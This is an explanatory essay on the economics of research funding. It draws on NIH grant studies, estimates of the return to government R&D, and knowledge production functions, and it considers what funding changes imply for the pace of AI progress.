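# How research funding affects the pace of discovery, and what that implies for AI progress

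## What has to be measured between a budget and a discovery

Governments, companies and charities fund research. Governments pay for much of the basic research in universities, which aims at understanding, whether or not a product is in view. Companies pay for most of the work that turns knowledge into products. The leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are companies, and they spend a large part of their money on computing. Economists have long asked how much the pace of discovery depends on research funding. For AI, this has become the practical question of whether progress would slow if investment did, and by how much.

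Much of the best evidence comes from a single funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of the economics of the agency, attributes this to its records, which let researchers match NIH grants to papers, papers to patents, and some patents to drugs. The NIH is also a large funder, with a budget of $47.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Over four fifths of its money goes to outside institutions, where it supports more than 300,000 people. But medicine is slow and heavily regulated, so its delays in particular may not carry over to software.

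### From money to use

Three links connect a budget to a discovery that people use. Money buys research effort, which is the real quantity of people, equipment and computing used for research in a year. Effort raises the level of knowledge, which is measured by the state of a technology or field, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. Knowledge then has to reach a clinic, a factory or a program.

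Even the first step from budget to discovery is slow. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, put the wait between applying for an NIH grant and receiving the money at 8 to 20 months, even when the application succeeds on the first attempt. The agency's most common research grant, the R01, then runs for four or five years, so a scientist who applies today may still be publishing the results six years from now.

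Other scientists pick up results fairly quickly. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (2006), Adams, Clemmons and Stephan tracked citations and found that science typically takes about three years to spread between universities, and about as long between firms and universities. Practical use takes longer, and estimates depend on which endpoint they use. *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science* (2019), a study of suppliers to the physics laboratory CERN, cites Edwin Mansfield's estimate of six to seven years from academic research to the first product that draws on it. It also cites James Adams's 1990 estimate of about twenty years until research shows up in an industry's productivity, or ten in computer science. The gap may be widening. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of patents that cite research on human-computer interaction,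 also cites a finding that across science as a whole, the average time between a paper and a patent citing it rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018, though the cause is unclear.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, uses a rule of thumb that research takes twenty years to affect the richest economies, then estimates how much longer it takes to reach everyone else. Average life expectancy worldwide, for example, reached 72.8 years in 2019, a level the United States had reached in 1976. From comparisons like this, Clancy estimates a further lag of 48 years for health and 60 for income. Adding the midpoint, 54, to the first twenty years gives a rough estimate of 74 years between a piece of research and its effect on the average person alive. Even the twenty-year lag is too long for many evaluations to capture. A funding cut made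 in 2026 would show up in US productivity statistics around 2046, so an evaluator who looks after five years will see only papers and a few patents.

### Level, growth, stability and concentration

People who argue about research budgets are often arguing about different properties of the funding. Its level is how much a funder spends in a year, and its growth is how fast that amount changes. Its stability is whether the people who depend on the money can count on getting it. Its concentration is how few people or problems share it.

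NIH's budget doubled in the five years to 2003, went more than a decade without sustained growth, grew by 3% to 9% a year from 2016 to 2023, and has been roughly flat since. Final budgets don't show the uncertainty that preceded them. The 2026 budget is 1.0% larger than the 2025 budget, but the White House had proposed a 40.6% cut, and a laboratory head deciding in 2025 whether to hire someone for three years had to take that possibility into account.

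*Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), the report that shaped American science policy after the war, distinguished the level of funding from its stability. Vannevar Bush wanted federal money for basic research, but his first principle was that, whatever the amount, there must be "stability of funds over a period of years". He also wanted the new funding agency to be able to commit money for five years or longer. He later came to worry about the level, and according to Sampat, he told Congress in 1963 that a country which pours enough money into research will inevitably support "the trivial and mediocre".

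Disputes over concentrating funding are nearly as old as the agency's grants. A 1958 review called for the money to go to the individuals and institutions best able to produce good work, but its panel also thought that science would gain in the long run from having first-rate institutions across the country. A policy can therefore lower output this decade and raise it in the next, and an estimate that covers only one of those periods will misstate the policy's overall effect.

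### Spending is not effort

A funder controls spending, but progress depends on research effort, and spending can rise faster than effort when the things research needs are scarce. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argued that this happens with researchers themselves. Most research spending is pay, and training a physicist takes years. When a government suddenly wants more physicists, their number barely changes, so part of the new money raises the pay of those already in the field. In US wage data, Goolsbee found the strongest effect in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not get the same raises, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the paper. That is evidence against a general boom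 in engineering pay, which would have raised their pay too.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high. Government spending also reduces research at firms without government contracts, because they too have to pay more for their engineers.

A modest rise in pay can produce an error of that size. Suppose a country spends $100 million on 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each, then raises the budget by 10%. It could employ 1,100 researchers at the old salary, but only 1,068 if competition for staff pushes salaries up by 3%. Research effort would then grow by 6.8%, and assuming 10% would overstate the increase by nearly half. Higher pay should in time attract more students into the field, so the loss is probably smaller over a decade than over two years.

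Over longer periods analysts deflate the budget, which means dividing it by an index of what research costs. NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* (2025) page describes the index for medicine, the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, as the change the agency's budget needs in order to keep its purchasing power. The correction can reverse the sign of a trend:

| | Fiscal year 2003 | Fiscal year 2026 | Change |
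|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget in current dollars | $27.2 billion | $47.5 billion | +75% |
| Price of biomedical research (2003 = 100) | 100 | about 195 | +95% |
| What the budget buys (2003 = 100) | 100 | 89.7 | −10.3% |

The first and last rows come from the Congressional Research Service. The middle row is calculated from them and comes to about 2.9% a year. To buy as much research as in 2003, NIH would have needed about $52.9 billion in 2026. A general price index would give a different figure, because scientists' salaries and the price of laboratory equipment don't change at the same rate as prices in general. The result also depends on which funds are counted. The budget series leaves out most emergency funds, although the 2009 stimulus law gave NIH more than $10 billion, equal to a third of its regular budget for that year.

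Besides people, AI research has a second large input called compute, which is the computing work used to build or run AI systems, counted in arithmetic operations. Researchers need it to test ideas and to train the models that a company releases, so it counts as research effort just as a scientist's working year does. Compute needs its own price index, and the correction usually runs in the opposite direction from the one for researchers' pay, because compute usually gets cheaper. If better chips cut the cost of an operation by a quarter in a year, an unchanged budget buys a third more operations. But when chips are scarce, as when physicists are scarce, spending rises and part of the increase goes into higher prices.

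### What to count as a discovery

Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so evaluators count outputs such as papers and citations. Papers appear soonest, but their number is the easiest to inflate, because a scientist can split one result into three papers. A simple count also gives a forgotten paper the same weight as one that founded a field. Citations correct for some of this, but they mostly measure attention among scientists. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) reports little overlap between the papers that other papers cite most and the papers that patents cite most. Inventors took up some of the papers most cited in patents only after years of neglect.

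Patents are closer to use. Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, traced 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, but 31% produced papers that private companies' patents later cited, so counting only the scientists' own patents misses most of the connection. Citations are imperfect evidence too, because applicants cite papers partly to satisfy legal rules, and patent records don't show when a student learns a technique on a grant and takes it to a company. The number of patents is also a poor measure of innovation overall. According to *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, US patenting climbed steeply while productivity growth has been slower since 1970 than before. Inventions may have become harder to turn into growth, but even so, a doubling of patents is very unlikely to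 mean that innovation has doubled.

New drugs are closer to what the public is paying for, but they are rare. In the same set of grants, about 5% produced a paper that a patent on a marketed drug later cited. If grants succeed independently at that rate, a program of twenty has a 36% chance of producing no such link, so it could look like a failure through bad luck alone. Sampat also notes that the usual data cover small-molecule drugs but omit biologics, the increasingly important medicines that come from living cells, and that counting new drugs does not measure how much health improves.

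Breakthroughs are a problem for all these counts. When a few results account for most of the value, the average of a small sample is a poor guide to the program as a whole, and a funder who rewards steady output will tend to get safe work. Some evaluators have tried working backwards from known successes. *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement* (2018) describes Project TRACES, a 1968 study that traced six innovations to the basic science beneath them, but only by looking back well over twenty years. This method can show that basic research mattered, but it can't give a success rate because it leaves out the research that led nowhere.

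Productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and equipment, should eventually reflect breakthroughs too, as long as people pay for the results, but it also reflects many other things. The economist Chad Jones, whose estimate Clancy uses, attributes about half of US growth in income per person since the 1950s to temporary gains such as more schooling and a larger share of the population working.

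The usual measure for AI is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test problems that a system solves. Scores come within days, which is a great advantage over the measures above. But the scale ends at 100%, so progress seems to stop once a test becomes too easy, and problems that leak into the training data inflate the result. A company can also raise its score by running an old method with more compute, which is a real gain in capability but involves no discovery. One way to separate the two is to measure how much compute a system needs to reach a fixed score.

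### Why a correlation is not enough

Even with good measures of funding and patents, a researcher who finds that better-funded fields produce more patents can't conclude that the money caused them, because funders look for promising fields. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the leukemia drug Gleevec. The drug's success may have led both public funders and companies to put more into research on cell signalling in cancer. Patents in that area would then have risen alongside the grants even if the grants were useless. Statistical controls for the burden of a disease or the popularity of a field help, but they account only for the kinds of promise that somebody has measured. Public money may also have merely replaced research that a company would otherwise have paid for.

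Researchers want a natural experiment, in which funding changed for reasons unrelated to the promise of the research. NIH's rules create small ones every year. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own specialty. The institute responsible for a disease then merges the rankings and pays for applications in order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good.

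Azoulay and colleagues give the example of two specialties within cancer research that each have five applications close to the funding cutoff, at $2 million apiece. Chance alone would give each specialty $5 million on average. If one gets two grants and the other three, the first ends up $1 million below that average and the second $1 million above it, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the science. With enough such cases, a researcher can compare what the lucky and unlucky specialties go on to produce. Because this comparison covers only grants near the cutoff, it is a much weaker guide to what would happen if the whole agency shrank by 40%. A cut that large would reach applications that reviewers ranked far higher and would put many laboratories out of work at once.

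### Elasticity

An effect measured in patents per $10 million in medicine is hard to apply to another field, so economists often convert it into an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, 10% more input gives about 5% more output. If the elasticity holds over larger changes, doubling the input multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

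Elasticities multiply along the chain from money to effort to output. In the salary example, 10% more money bought 6.8% more effort, an elasticity of 0.68. If the elasticity of output with respect to effort is 0.5, then its elasticity with respect to money is 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34. Two economists could report 0.5 and 0.34 for the same program and both be right, because one started from effort and the other from dollars. The measurement period also matters. When research takes ten or twenty years to be used, an elasticity measured after three years will usually be smaller than the long-run one. A forecaster who plugs that smaller number into a knowledge production function, the equation that links effort to the rate of progress, will underestimate the effect of funding.

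## How to estimate what extra research money buys

Economists have estimated how extra research money affects whole economies, fields of research and individual scientists. In the United States, a dollar added to the stock of civilian public research seems to raise national output by more than a dollar a year. Yet a scientist who wins a $1.7 million grant publishes only about one more paper than a similar scientist who just misses it. These results can both be right, because comparing two scientists leaves out nearly everyone else whom the money affects.

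### The whole economy

The broadest approach is to look at a country's productivity after its government changes its research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, did this for research and development (R&D) in the postwar United States, and revised their estimates in December 2025. They collected the amounts Congress voted for research at the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation, which together account for around 90% of federal research spending. They used the amounts voted rather than the amounts spent because the money can take years to go out, and companies may react before it does.

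Congress sometimes changes research budgets for reasons that also affect productivity. If it raises them in a recession to stimulate the economy, the later recovery could look like a result of the research. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined 257 large changes, meaning increases of at least 5% after inflation or cuts of at least 2.5%. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each one. They set aside 46 that Congress made in response to the state of the economy, including NIH's stimulus money in 2009. Most of the others had longer-term motives, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. The results were similar when they used all 257 changes.

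The estimates use R&D capital, a running total of past research spending in which older spending loses about 16% of its value each year. Fieldhouse and Mertens studied increases in civilian funding large enough to raise the government's total R&D capital by 1% at the peak. Productivity barely moved for several years, then rose slowly to about 0.2% higher after 15 years. The effect became statistically clear only 8 to 15 years after the funding vote. Part of the delay arose because spending hardly changed for the first year and a half and took about six years to peak.

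Other measures rose in a plausible order. The number of researchers rose three to eight years after the vote, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates rose after seven or eight years. An index that weights patents by their value to investors rose seven to 13 years after the vote. If productivity had risen before any of these, something other than research would be the more likely cause.

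Part of the 0.2% came from the additional schools, roads and water systems that state and local governments built after the increases. After removing that contribution, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that each 1% of extra government R&D capital raises productivity by about 0.11%. Civilian research makes up about half of that capital, so a 1% rise in civilian R&D capital alone raises productivity by 0.045% to 0.06%.

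These elasticities are small because the capital is worth only around 6% of a year's national output. Dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives about 1.8, so an extra dollar of R&D capital adds about $1.80 to output every year. Across Fieldhouse and Mertens's methods, the return on civilian research is 140% to 210% a year before depreciation. Maintaining a dollar of R&D capital takes only about 16 cents of new research a year. They cite an estimate of 55% for the return on companies' own research. One possible reason for the gap is that 34% of federal civilian research money goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research money.

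The same method gives no usable answer for defense research. The estimated elasticities run from −0.13 to 0.20, each with a wide margin of error. Secrecy may keep military results from civilian companies, or the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes another study that did find a gain. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) compared industries across rich countries and found that a lasting 1% rise in an industry's defense research eventually raises its productivity by about 0.08%. Clancy suggests that some of this gain may come from civilian research, because countries that spend more on one tend to spend more on the other.

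The main weakness of the national estimate is that it comes from one country, with about seventy years of data and few large swings in funding. The biggest swing was the space race. Leaving out NASA hardly changes the central estimate but makes it much less certain, and leaving out the years around 1960 makes the result only marginally significant. Clancy also points out that Sputnik, the first satellite, may have shown Congress that space research was about to produce results. If so, funding rose because discoveries were already likely, as may also have happened with Gleevec. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to correct for this with the share prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies, which should rise when investors expect breakthroughs, but investors don't foresee everything. The estimate is also an average over the postwar period, so it will be too high for today if research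 productivity has fallen.

Arnaud Dyèvre got around the shortage of data by studying companies. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024) uses patents to match each company with the government research closest to its own technology. When the Energy Department does more solar research, for example, the amount of relevant public research rises for a solar company but not for a drug company. Clancy reports that Dyèvre, using more than 7,000 observations, found that 1% more government R&D raises a company's productivity by about 0.024% after five years. Patents are a rough guide to what a company does, and companies also benefit from research outside their own technology. But the national data have different problems, so the sizable gains in both studies are some evidence that the effect is real. The studies also roughly agree about the slowdown in US productivity growth after the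 1960s. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of it to slower growth in government research, and Dyèvre attributes about a third.

### One field of research

The NIH funding cutoff allows a tighter comparison, between research areas that were lucky and unlucky with applications close to it. Azoulay and colleagues defined an area as one disease studied with one set of scientific methods in one year, and used the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants.

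To check whether NIH money had simply replaced company money, the researchers counted all private patents that cited research similar to the area's, regardless of who funded that research. If NIH money had only replaced company money, the total would not have changed. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so evaluating only the target disease will miss about half of the effect.

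The study's published estimate is 2.7 more patents for each extra $10 million. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), an earlier NBER summary, put the figure at 3.1, and an earlier working paper by Azoulay and colleagues put it at 2.3. The average research area received about $41 million and had 24.8 related patents. Compared with those averages, $10 million is about 25% more money and 2.7 patents is about 11% more output, which gives an elasticity of 0.44. The earlier estimates of 2.3 and 3.1 patents would give 0.38 and 0.51. An elasticity below 1 doesn't prove that returns diminish, because many of the 24.8 patents are based on companies' own research and wouldn't grow in proportion to NIH's budget.

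Only 1,999 of the 232,276 private patents in the data protect an approved drug. If the additional patents are typical, NIH would have to spend about $430 million to get one more that does. The study also compares areas with each other, so it can't measure anything that affects all of them equally. If Congress gave every area more money at once, scientists' pay might rise everywhere, as Goolsbee found for physicists, and each dollar would buy less research than when only one area gets more money.

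Some evidence comes from outside medicine too. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite Myers and Lanahan (2022), who found that Energy Department grants to small companies led to large gains for other companies.

### One grant

The smallest estimates come from studies of individual scientists. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used the funding cutoff to compare similar winners and losers among applicants for NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers without it. *The Long-Term Effect of Research Grants on the Scientific Output of University Professors* (2021) likewise found that grants in Luxembourg led to a modest rise in output, but the effect disappeared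 about five years after the grant.

Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020) contrast the result with another American study, in which an extra $1 million of federal research funding for a university was associated with 10 more articles. That is 17 times as many per dollar, so we can't conclude that a paper costs $1.7 million.

Much of the difference probably arises because applicants who just miss the cutoff can reapply or go to a foundation. If an unsuccessful applicant raises $1.2 million elsewhere over the five years, comparing them with the winner of a $1.7 million grant measures the effect of only $500,000. Jacob and Lefgren say their result fits a competitive market for research funding.

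But a foundation that supports the losing applicant may turn down a third scientist, whose unwritten papers don't appear in the comparison. Losing a grant can therefore reduce science's total output by much more than it reduces the applicant's. This matters when estimating the effect of a general cut. When one application fails, other funders can often replace the lost funding, but when thousands fail in the same year, the applicants compete for the same foundation money and most can't replace it.

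The comparison also leaves out spillovers, the benefits that research brings to people who didn't do it. It counts the applicant's papers, but not a rival laboratory's use of a method or a drug that a company develops from a published result. National productivity includes both if they raise output. An applicant deciding whether to spend two months on a proposal should use the estimate for a single grant, but a legislature setting an agency's budget needs one that includes other people's gains and losses.

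### Whether public money replaces private money

Public funding is worth less if it leads companies or charities to spend less on research, an effect called crowding out. Fieldhouse and Mertens found a small effect in the opposite direction. For each additional federal dollar of civilian R&D capital, private R&D capital rose by up to 20 cents. After increases in defense research, private R&D capital rose by as much as 85 cents within about five years, but it later fell below its starting point by a similar amount.

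Most studies of medicine find more private research where there is more public research. Toole (2007), as described by Sampat, followed seven classes of medicine and found that drug companies spent more on research where NIH had spent more. Blume-Kohout (2012) studied 67 groups of diseases and found that NIH funding was followed by more drugs entering the first stage of human trials, but found no reliable effect on the last stage. Both acknowledge that a promising discovery could have attracted both public and private money. The patent counts from Azoulay and colleagues are better evidence, because luck at the funding cutoff has little to do with how promising the research is, and they also show a net gain.

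Large-scale crowding out therefore looks unlikely in civilian research. The 20 cents may still overstate the increase in research effort, since some of it may go to higher pay. The evidence also gives little reason to expect companies to make up for a cut in public research. If the relationship also holds for cuts, they would spend slightly less themselves.

### The marginal grant

The grants that a budget change adds or removes may not be typical. The marginal grant is the last one a funder can afford. If reviewers rank applications accurately, it is also the weakest, and a 10% cut would reduce results by less than 10%.

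Li and Agha (2015) tested the ranking on grants that NIH had funded. According to Sampat, they found that better scores predicted more publications, more highly cited papers and more patents, even after controlling for the applicant's prestige. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. Within that group, the scores predicted a grant's productivity poorly.

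These findings are compatible. Reviewers seem able to separate strong applications from mediocre ones, but not to rank the strong ones against each other. So if an agency funds only the top fifth of applications, the marginal grant is probably about as good as the average one, and a modest cut would reduce output roughly in proportion. A large expansion would probably add proportionally less output, because it would eventually fund applications that reviewers can tell are weaker. Neither analysis could include rejected applications, because they produced no grant to measure.

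Cutting the lowest-ranked grants could even reduce discoveries by more than those grants' share of the budget, if reviewers tend to rank unusual ideas low. Sampat cites Greenblatt and Azoulay (2025), who found that NIH is less likely to renew grants for risky research, especially for new scientists. Nobody has shown how many of the rare big successes come from grants near the cutoff.

### What a 40% smaller NIH would have missed

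*What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat, 2025), a paper in Science, applies the idea of the marginal grant to a very large cut. As Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, it uses reviewers' scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants that NIH made from 1980 to 2007. These are the "at-risk" grants, which a smaller agency would presumably not have funded. The four economists then looked for links between those grants and the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved from 2000 to 2023. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the results:

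| Link between a drug's patents and NIH | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link to any NIH grant | 40 | 7.1% |
| Direct link to an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| Cites any NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59.4% |
| Cites a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51.4% |
| At least a quarter of its citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7% |

A direct link means that the patent acknowledges support from the grant. The table calculates the 331 and 286 from the published percentages.

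A drug is counted in the fourth row if its patents cite at least one paper from an at-risk grant, even if they also cite other NIH-funded papers. The row therefore doesn't show that half of these drugs would not exist without the at-risk grants. Suppose that 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants and that a grant's score had no effect on whether patents cited its papers. A drug whose patents cited four NIH-funded papers would then have an 87% chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant (1 − 0.6⁴). Among drugs with any NIH citation, the actual share with at least one such citation was 86%. This is only an illustration, because the number of citations varies from drug to drug, but it shows how the grants lost in a 40% cut can be linked to nearly every drug that draws on NIH research without being essential to most of them.

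A citation also doesn't show that the inventors needed the paper, since they may have cited it only as background. Another laboratory might have made the same finding two years later, in which case the cut would only have delayed the drug. And some of the scientists who lost an NIH grant would have found other money, as Jacob and Lefgren's applicants seem to have done. The last row of the table is meant to pick out the drugs that relied more heavily on at-risk research, but the 25% threshold is arbitrary, and even for those drugs, no one knows what would have happened without the grants.

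Other omissions make the effect look too small. The study leaves out NIH research after 2007, and it doesn't count a paper that influenced a drug only through a second paper. It also can't count what scientists would have discovered later if a cut had not ended their careers. So 14 and 286 aren't lower and upper limits on the number of lost drugs.

The study is more informative about the marginal grant. Of the 40 drugs with a direct link to NIH, 14 (35%) were linked to an at-risk grant, close to the 40% one would expect if low-ranked grants were as useful as the others. The sample is small, but the result fits Fang and colleagues' finding that scores are poor predictors of which funded grants will do well.

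### A 10% cut, worked through

The estimates from Fieldhouse and Mertens can be turned into a forecast. Suppose the US government permanently cuts civilian research spending by 10% after inflation, having previously kept it level. R&D capital falls gradually, because past research still counts. With 16% depreciation a year, the shortfall after *t* years is 10% × (1 − 0.84^t). Multiplying it by the elasticity, 0.045 to 0.06, gives the loss of productivity:

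| Years after spending falls | Shortfall in civilian R&D capital | Loss of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.07% to 0.10% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.26% to 0.35% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.37% to 0.50% |
| 15 | 9.3% | 0.42% to 0.56% |
| Long run | 10% | 0.45% to 0.60% |

Over the first ten years, the 10% cut would lower annual productivity growth by about 0.04 or 0.05 percentage points. Business productivity grew by 0.87% a year from 2010 to 2021, so growth would slow to about 0.82% or 0.83%, a change too small to notice in the yearly statistics. The cut would also save only about 0.06% of national output a year, because civilian R&D capital has averaged 3.9% of output since the war and replacing 16% of it each year costs about 0.6% of output. If the loss of productivity extends to the whole economy, output after ten years would be lower by six to eight times the annual saving.

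The uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because 0.045 to 0.06 is only the spread of the main central estimates. When Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate civilian and defense research separately, the 95% confidence interval for the civilian elasticity runs from 0.03 to about 0.095, so the loss after ten years could be from 0.25% to 0.8%. If they also leave out NASA, the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The calculation assumes that a cut does as much harm as an equal increase does good, although about two thirds of the 257 changes were increases. It also counts the years from when spending falls, which may be more than a year after Congress votes.

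Dyèvre's estimate for companies is a partial check on the table. By that estimate, a 10% change in government R&D would change productivity by about 0.24% after five years, slightly below the table's 0.26% to 0.35%. A somewhat lower figure is not surprising, because Dyèvre's measure covers all federally funded research, including defense.

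## What a constant, growing or reduced budget does over time

The forecast for a 10% cut treated past research as a stock that depreciates at a fixed rate, which is good enough for a small change. Over decades, it matters more that each discovery changes how hard the next one is to make. The knowledge production function includes this effect, so we can use it to work out what happens to a field when its research effort keeps growing, stops growing or suddenly drops.

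### The equation

The function is

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the knowledge a field gains in a year. *S* is research effort, and *A* is the level of knowledge. The constant θ (theta) sets how much progress a unit of effort brings and covers everything the other terms leave out, such as how well laboratories are run.

The duplication exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of that yearly gain with respect to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the gain. If λ is below 1, the gain less than doubles, perhaps because researchers repeat one another's work.

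The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how existing knowledge affects new research. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easier problems. If β is 0, each doubling of knowledge doubles what the same effort adds. If β is 1, the two effects cancel and constant effort adds the same amount every year. If β is above 1, constant effort adds less each year.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = θ·S^λ·A^(−β). If knowledge doubles while effort stays the same, the growth rate falls to 87% of its old value when β is 0.2, to half when β is 1, and to an eighth when β is 3.

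The equation began as a model of whole economies. Paul Romer's 1990 version set λ to 1 and β to 0, so a fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage forever, and doubling their number would double the rate. Crawford's *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of the theory, explains that Romer chose this form partly because it was easy to work with. Jones (1995) showed that it didn't fit the record of the industrial economies and proposed a modified model. The United States had fewer than 200,000 research scientists and engineers in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987, yet income per person grew no faster. Setting β above 0 accounts for this.

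### Effort that keeps growing

Suppose effort grows at a steady rate *n*. The growth rate of knowledge stays constant only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which requires λ·n = β·g. Rearranged, this gives the long-run growth rate:

g = (λ/β) · n = r · n

The ratio *r* is the returns to research. If knowledge grows faster than *r·n*, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows. If knowledge grows more slowly than *r·n*, growth speeds up.

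*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the United States. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, so *r* was roughly 0.27. On that estimate, the growth rate of research effort would have to rise permanently by one percentage point to raise productivity growth permanently by about a quarter of a point. Raising the budget once and then holding it level speeds up progress only for a time.

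### Effort that stops growing

Erdil and colleagues also solve the equation for any path of effort. The quantity A^β rises each year by β·θ·S^λ, so when effort is constant, it rises in a straight line. The growth rate *t* years after effort stops growing is then

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

where *g₀* is the growth rate at the start. Take a field that grows 10% a year, with β equal to 1. Its growth falls to 5% after ten years, 3.3% after twenty and 2.5% after thirty. Progress slows but doesn't stop, and knowledge still doubles in the first ten years.

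Growth halves after 1/(β·g₀) years. In a field that was growing steadily before the freeze, β·g₀ equals λ·n, so growth halves sooner if effort had been rising faster. With λ equal to 1, growth halves after 20 years if effort had been rising 5% a year, and after five years if it had been rising 20% a year.

A budget that is constant in dollars does worse, because it buys a little less research each year. In the same example, with λ also equal to 1 and prices rising 2.9% a year, as they have in biomedical research, growth would fall to 4.0% after ten years instead of 5%. Progress does eventually stop in this case, because effort that shrinks at a constant rate adds up to a finite total. Knowledge could never exceed about 4.4 times its starting level.

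### A single halving of effort

If a funder halves research effort once and then lets it grow at the old rate *n*, effort stays ln 2/*n* years behind its old path, which is the time effort takes to double. In the long run, knowledge falls behind by the same number of years and its growth returns to the old rate. The delay is about 7 years if effort grows 10% a year, 14 years at 5% and 35 years at 2%. This long-run delay does not depend on λ or β.

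The delay builds up slowly. With λ equal to 1, the field at first loses half a year of progress each year. If effort grows 5% a year, the field is 4.4 years behind after ten years and 7.6 after twenty.

The table compares the three cases for a field in which λ and β are both 1 and effort and knowledge had each been growing 10% a year, compounded continuously. Each cell shows the level of knowledge, with its growth rate in brackets.

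| Years after the change | Effort keeps growing 10% a year | Effort stops growing | Effort halves, then grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (5%) |
| 10 | 2.7 (10%) | 2.0 (5%) | 1.9 (7.3%) |
| 20 | 7.4 (10%) | 3.0 (3.3%) | 4.2 (8.8%) |
| 30 | 20.1 (10%) | 4.0 (2.5%) | 10.5 (9.5%) |

For about the first 12 years, the freeze does less damage than the halving. After that it does more, and the gap keeps widening, so a comparison after ten years would make the freeze look better even though it is worse in the long run. The calculation assumes that a field can halve its effort and immediately start growing again, without losing its best people or half-finished projects.

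### Moore's Law, crops, medicine and firms

These forecasts depend on β being greater than 0. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether constant research effort can sustain constant percentage growth. It measured effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. It usually measured output as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology. Research productivity is output divided by effort.

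Bloom, Jones and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth, around 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Their 2017 working paper adds up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold over the period while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, or by 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8% by the 35% growth rate gives a β of about 0.2.

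Most of their other cases point the same way:

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β | Years until growth halves if effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 19 |
| Moore's Law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 15 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 10 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 16 |
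| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 29 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – | – |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold | – | – |
| Sales of 469 firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 | 9 |

The last column is calculated from their estimates using the formula for frozen effort. Their published estimate of β for the whole economy is slightly lower, at 3.1. All values of β assume λ is 1.

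The crop rows cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pests and weeds, research productivity falls less, and for cotton it rises. In medicine, they measured output in years of life saved, and effort by the number of papers or clinical trials on a disease. Some fields may get easier before they get harder. For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s, then dropped from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one by 2006.

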